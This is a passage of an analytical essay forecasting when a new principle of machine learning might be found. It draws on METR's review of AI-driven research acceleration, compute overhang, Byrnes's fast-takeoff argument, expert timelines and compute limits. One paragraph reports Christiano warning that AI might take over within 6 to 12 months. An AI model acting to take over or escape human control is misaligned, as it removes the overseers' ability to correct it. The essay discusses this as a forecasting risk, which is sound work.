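| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |
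| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. AECI is also becoming less informative, because the best models now get nearly everything right on many of its tests.

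METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI contributes 80% of that, counted multiplicatively, then AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. The AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November forecast. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI alone makes it about 1.2 times as fast.

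Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's remain very uncertain.

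The acceleration may have started to matter some months before METR finished its review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The restriction to well-specified tasks matters more than the exact multiple in the search for a missing idea, because in such tasks somebody has already decided what to do and what counts as success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Coming up with a new principle of learning would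 be a contribution of that kind.

### Ten times the labour or more compute

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of overall progress may understate how much faster researchers have become. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms.

Suppose training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years' progress in one year would then require effective compute to grow 81-fold. If training compute still triples, the efficiency of algorithms has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year.

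Finding those improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each, so tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times the labour. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have also used up more of the easy improvements. She estimates a labour uplift of perhaps 10, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

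Cotra describes this as giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than a team of ten. If the uplift applied fully to Sutskever's problem, a ten-year search would take one year. Sutskever also thinks that new ideas have rarely needed much compute. If he is right, faster researchers should shorten the search for this idea even more than they speed up the rest of AI research. This assumes that AI helps as much with new principles as it does with code, and so far there isn't much evidence that it does.

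Cotra's calculation also leaves out extra compute for experiments. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more of it, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which isn't the same thing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

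If labour and compute both triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up instead of all of it. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once the extra compute is counted. If the total acceleration is twofold, AI contributes a speed-up of less than 1.4 times, which would shorten a ten-year search by less than three years.

If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration should also weaken if compute growth slows around 2030. Such a slowdown would matter less if Cotra is right, because more of the speed-up comes from labour that improves as the models do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other things.

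### What the proofs of 2026 show

The best evidence that AI can have ideas people haven't had comes from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 80 years.

In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ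 only in some plus and minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that no method using a modest number of additions and multiplications works for the permanent.

These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people have written in obvious ways. Generations of excellent mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Proving a result like that requires inventing intermediate claims that appear nowhere in the question, so the systems must be able to find unstated ideas on the way to a stated goal.

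The missing principle of learning is less clearly defined than a conjecture, which specifies exactly what to prove, because "learns as well as a person" could mean many things. It is also harder to check. Each step of a proof is right or wrong, so a computer can check it and the system can try again thousands of times. A proposed learning method needs experiments, which use compute and can mislead, since some methods look good in small models and fail in large ones.

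Researchers could make the problem more like mathematics by choosing a good score. They could, for instance, ask for the method that produces the best model from a fixed 100 million words, or the best player of an unfamiliar game after ten hours of practice. An AI could then propose methods, test them on small models and keep the best, much as it searches for a proof. This seems the most likely way for current systems to find Sutskever's idea, and it doesn't require them to have good taste. But they might find tricks that raise the score and don't carry over to anything else, which is Sutskever's complaint about how companies train models now. Someone would have to keep designing new tests, and models were still bad at designing them, according to METR's November update.

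The proofs are also weak evidence of how often such searches succeed, which is what matters when forecasting the discovery of one particular idea. Companies announce the problems their systems solve and have less reason to list the ones they don't. Solving three out of ten famous problems would be extraordinary. Solving three out of 1,000 would still be impressive, but it would give much less reason to expect success on any particular problem.

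Even so, the proofs should make long searches seem less likely than they did in 2025. The past rate of solving mathematical conjectures stopped being a good guide to future progress once the right tools existed, and the history of AI research could become an equally poor guide to when a learning principle will be found.

### Copies that think alike

Patel asked Sutskever what would happen if a company ran a million copies of him on a server, all working on different ideas. Sutskever said there would be diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently, and he wasn't sure how much value copies of himself would add.

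As an example with invented numbers, suppose each copy of a model has an independent 1% chance of finding the idea in a year. Then at least one of 1,000 copies would almost certainly find it that year. But if there is a 90% chance that no copy would ever consider the idea, because of the way the model thinks, the chance of success can't exceed 10%, even with a billion copies. Patel remarked that models from different companies are strikingly similar, which Sutskever attributed to pre-training on the same data. If so, using several companies' models might not help much either.

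Sutskever did add that reinforcement learning is starting to make models differ, and companies could train them to differ on purpose. Better models also come out every few months, so an idea that no copy would consider in 2026 might be obvious in 2028. If Cotra is right, AI makes each human researcher faster as well as adding more workers. The people directing the work still think differently from each other, and that variety remains unless companies remove them. Copies can also test ideas in parallel, even if they are poor at having them. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason not to assume that discoveries will grow in proportion to the number of agents, but AI could still make a difference.

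### Forecasts after November 2026

METR's assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several well-known forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier.

Patel's change of view is the most relevant here. When he interviewed Sutskever, he expected full AGI in 10 to 20 years, and in a June 2025 essay he said his timelines were long mainly because AI lacked continual learning. According to Mowshowitz, he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He must therefore think either that AI can do without human-like learning or that somebody, possibly an AI, will work out how to achieve it within about four years.

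Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human feedback, moved even further. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of AI able to build a structure that captures most of a star's energy at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he said that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. This was a warning about what could happen, so it isn't directly comparable with Patel's median date.

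On 27 November Patel released a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Kokotajlo thinks AI can fully automate AI research before anyone finds Sutskever's idea. He considers it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027, and expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" as research accelerates. On this view, automated researchers would produce the human-like learner, possibly before Sutskever's range begins, even though current methods can't produce it directly.

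Erdil's main doubt is whether a software-only singularity could continue for many orders of magnitude without more compute or real-world data. He doesn't think the evidence is good enough to give that a high probability. His median for full automation is 2040, which is much later than Kokotajlo's date but close to the middle of the range Sutskever gave for his learner. It is also earlier than the title of Erdil's April 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggests.

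METR's figures give Erdil some support, since a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks is far less than ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo can answer that the speed-up was negligible a year or two earlier and that METR found nothing that was about to stop it from growing. The public evidence doesn't settle this because it can't show whether AI is getting better at having research ideas or only at carrying them out. The redacted evidence might show which is true.

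Mowshowitz accepts that things are accelerating but worries that some people are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli questions how much of the acceleration AI has caused.

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store. This prediction bears on Sutskever's complaint about learning. Most of the games are unlike each other, and many are too obscure for a company to train on one by one. A person can usually become competent at a new game in a few hours, so if AI does it in a similar amount of play, that would be some of the first good evidence that the gap in learning is closing. If AI needs thousands of hours on each game, Erdil's prediction could come true even if Sutskever is right about what is missing.

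## How quickly powerful AI would follow the idea

Sutskever's "5 to 20 years" covers both finding the idea and developing it into a powerful system. An earlier example combined a search averaging seven years with a fixed four years of development, which gave a 10–90 range of about 5 to 20 years. If development takes only one year, the range is 21 months to 17 years. The system probably arrives sooner, but the forecast is less precise because its upper end is about ten times its lower end, instead of four times.

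### Compute overhang

Development could be quick if the necessary computers already exist when somebody has the idea. Forecasters call this a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has the software. Once someone develops the software, many such systems could soon be running. If the software comes first, early systems are expensive and rare.

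That definition concerns running finished systems, but an overhang can also speed up training. *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes a case where somebody finds the algorithm for AGI before companies have made their training runs as large as they could. Those companies can then train bigger versions of it without waiting for more chips.

In an example with invented numbers, the first convincing demonstration of a human-like learner takes 1 unit of compute, and a version that surpasses people takes 100,000. If the largest feasible run is 10 units and that limit grows fourfold a year, developers have to wait about 6.6 years. If they can already use a million units, they don't have to wait, but they would probably still scale up gradually because small tests can be misleading. Five tenfold steps of three months each, followed by six months of learning on the job, take 21 months. If each copy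 of the finished system needs ten chips, a company with a million chips can run 100,000 copies.

The compute overhang grows until someone finds the idea. If hardware prices and spending change at the rates Genewein and colleagues use, finding it five years later would mean having about 740 times as much physical compute available. A longer search could therefore mean faster development once the idea is found, though growth in compute will probably slow before then.

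Alexander makes a similar argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to invest in it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. But he expects leading companies to avoid new paradigms while the old one keeps improving, so whoever has the idea may first have to persuade someone else to provide the computers.

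### Byrnes's case for very fast development

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects much faster development than this. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which is close to Sutskever's range. He expects that paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, possibly within a single training run.

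Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks it runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout and starts with almost no knowledge. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", and that companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

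A different algorithm would have a different relationship between compute and performance. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, and that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100 chips at full speed could finish that training in about three weeks. The compute used to train Grok 4 would cover roughly 25,000 such runs.

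Byrnes also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive result and superintelligence. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks this limits how far they can go. He compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had to learn from scratch, but once it could play as well as a skilled person, it needed little extra work to become far better. If he is right, researchers will do most of the difficult work before anyone else takes an interest.

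Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in a reply. He expects researchers to find a crude, wasteful version of the algorithm first and to run it on very large computers, perhaps combined with a language model. He expects somebody to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took years to develop. He estimates that even in Go, a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

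Another commenter suggests that the brain may combine about 20 innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful by itself, and AI might improve gradually as researchers find them. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the pieces wouldn't do anything language models can't already do, so it wouldn't look impressive. That could be true, but it means that a lack of visible progress can't count against his view.

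Byrnes's estimate of the compute needed is the weakest part of the argument, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. One commenter points out that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. But there could be a large overhang even if Byrnes is badly wrong. If training took 10,000 times as much compute as he thinks, it would still take less than Grok 4 did. The error would matter more for his prediction that tens of thousands of groups will be able to build the system.

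Learning also takes time. Byrnes thinks a system could go from knowing nothing to adult level in a couple of weeks by running faster than a brain and pooling experience from many copies. Fitting twenty years of learning into two weeks requires roughly a 500-fold speed-up. That might be possible for reading and programming, but not for learning from a six-month drug trial. Byrnes avoids part of this problem by defining superintelligence as the ability to work things out, rather than as already knowing them. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) needs the knowledge as well, so it could take much longer to develop than a human-like learner.

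Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group builds powerful AI. He gives a higher chance, about 10%, that progress will suddenly jump ahead by at least two years before AI can fully automate AI research.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools comparable to programming software, but since 2025 AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Language models now look more useful in the search for a new principle of learning than he expected, though these proofs don't show that they can find one.

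### What Sutskever expects to happen

Sutskever expects development to be more gradual. He told Patel that even if Safe Superintelligence (SSI) went straight for superintelligence, it would release the system gradually. He had come to think it was more important to show people powerful AI in advance, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine it properly. The learning system he describes would also need time to learn each job after release. Patel observed that new employees at SSI probably become productive within about six months, which gives a rough idea of how long a system that learned at human speed might take.

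Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible once many such learners were at work, but he found it hard to say how rapid because "the world is just really big" and different parts of it move at different speeds.

He also expected rivals to catch up. They would learn from a release that "something different is possible", though not how the new method worked, and would start trying to work it out. Patel suggested that the first company could have copies of its AI learn every job and combine what they learned, leaving rivals far behind. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but his intuition was that companies would specialise, because each would have used a lot of compute and experience to become very good at something.

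Patel gave a slower forecast a few weeks later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects continual learning to improve gradually, as models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt has since GPT-3. Human-level continual learning might come 5 to 10 years after the first versions. He thinks using an early version will make it clear how the developer built it, so other companies will soon copy it. On this view, most of the wait would come after the first breakthrough.

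### How long earlier ideas took

Past lags support both fast copying and slower development:

| Starting point | Later system | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2 years 11 months |
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
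| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 5 months |

GPT-3 took several thousand times as much compute as all the experiments in the transformer paper. With an overhang, a company could skip much of the wait for hardware but would still have to learn how to train the larger models. This is a reason to expect a new idea to lead to a large system in less than the three years between the transformer paper and GPT-3, though not necessarily in a few months.

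The o1 lags are much shorter, but they measure how long rivals took to respond to a finished product. OpenAI took longer to develop o1 itself. Press reports of a secret reasoning project there date from November 2023, and Google researchers had published a paper in January 2022 showing that models do better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. o1 came out two years and eight months after that paper, nearly as long as the gap between the transformer and GPT-3.

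o1 was also easier for rivals to reproduce than Sutskever's idea might be. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning but said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which competitors could apply to language models they already had. Some were probably working on similar methods before September 2024. A learner that replaced pre-training would require more new engineering and give rivals less to reuse, so they might need a year or two to catch up instead of a few months.

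### How much warning people would get

If AI progress depends on compute, people outside the AI companies should be able to see powerful AI coming, because they can watch data centres go up, follow spending and test each new model. Davidson estimates about three years between partial and full automation, which isn't long to prepare, and Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. But AI would already have a large, measurable effect on work at the start of those three years. Companies could still hide how much AI was speeding up their own research.

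A missing idea gives no comparable signal. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of finding the idea in the next year stays the same however long the search has already gone on. Genewein and colleagues say that, of the routes to superintelligence they consider, only scaling lets forecasters fit a model to past data. They call predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible". SSI has published nothing about its research, so outsiders can't tell whether it is succeeding.

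How much warning people would get after somebody found the idea depends mainly on whether early versions were useful. Byrnes expects almost none, because developers may reach superintelligence before they have finished testing the new method, let alone released it. If Patel is right that continual learning will improve in stages, people could have 5 to 10 years. In Greenblatt's scenario, where the first version is crude, they would probably have at least a year if its developer didn't keep it secret.

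Outsiders could still watch for a small model that learns an unfamiliar skill as quickly as a person, or for a secretive company that suddenly buys much more compute, although Nvidia's deal with SSI shows that such purchases are hard to interpret. Counting chips also helps outsiders estimate how many copies of the resulting AI a company could run, but not when the idea will come.

### What a limit on compute would delay

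A limit on compute directly delays AI that depends on scaling. Suppose a milestone is three years away with effective compute growing tenfold a year. If governments froze physical compute and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the wait would be 6.3 years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that, making the wait longer, because companies would also have less compute for experiments.

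The same limit delays a missing idea only to the extent that researchers need compute to find it. If a limit made experiments take twice as long, a hypothetical ten-year search that spends two years waiting for experiments would take twelve years. If experiments took up eight of the ten years, it would take eighteen. Byrnes thinks the search depends on researchers who work with toy models and publish their results freely, so he expects limits on large data centres to have little effect. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains in training efficiency came from methods that help more at larger scales, which suggests that a limit would slow at least some kinds of research.

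Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research without restricting compute wouldn't work, because companies would keep getting more out of their existing methods as they trained larger models. That argument applies to AI that depends on scaling. If Byrnes is right that powerful AI needs a new idea, only restricting research would delay the idea much, and he thinks governments have little hope of doing that.

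A limit on compute could lead companies to find the idea sooner by giving them a reason to look for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had restricted access to advanced chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 with about a tenth of the GPU hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek did this by improving known methods, so it isn't evidence that scarcity leads to new principles of learning. But if 5% of AI research effort now goes into looking for alternatives (an invented figure), a limit that raised the share to 10% would double that effort, provided total funding didn't fall.

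A limit on compute could slow progress after the idea was found, even if it didn't delay the idea itself. A company with fewer chips would take longer to scale up its learner and could run fewer copies of it. To have this effect, the limit would have to cover the number of chips, not just the size of training runs. If governments banned AI development for five years while hardware improved at its usual rate, the same budget would buy about 7.6 times as much compute when the ban ended, and progress might then jump.

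AI Impacts looked for jumps after a pause in other technologies in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no clear ones. Land speed records came closest, but the effect was partial and didn't last. This is a reason to doubt that a jump after a pause is inevitable, though few technologies have had a main input that kept improving as quickly as compute while nobody could use it.

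A limit on compute would also become less effective once somebody had built the system, because others would learn to match it with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold. If the 20-fold rate continued, a group with a thousandth of the original compute could catch up in 2.3 years, compared with 6.3 years at a threefold rate. A commenter on the post objects that the high estimate depends on a few models whose developers made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so the slower rate may be closer for a system that was efficient from the start. But an efficient system would also need less compute, so more groups could build one without waiting for the requirement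 to fall.
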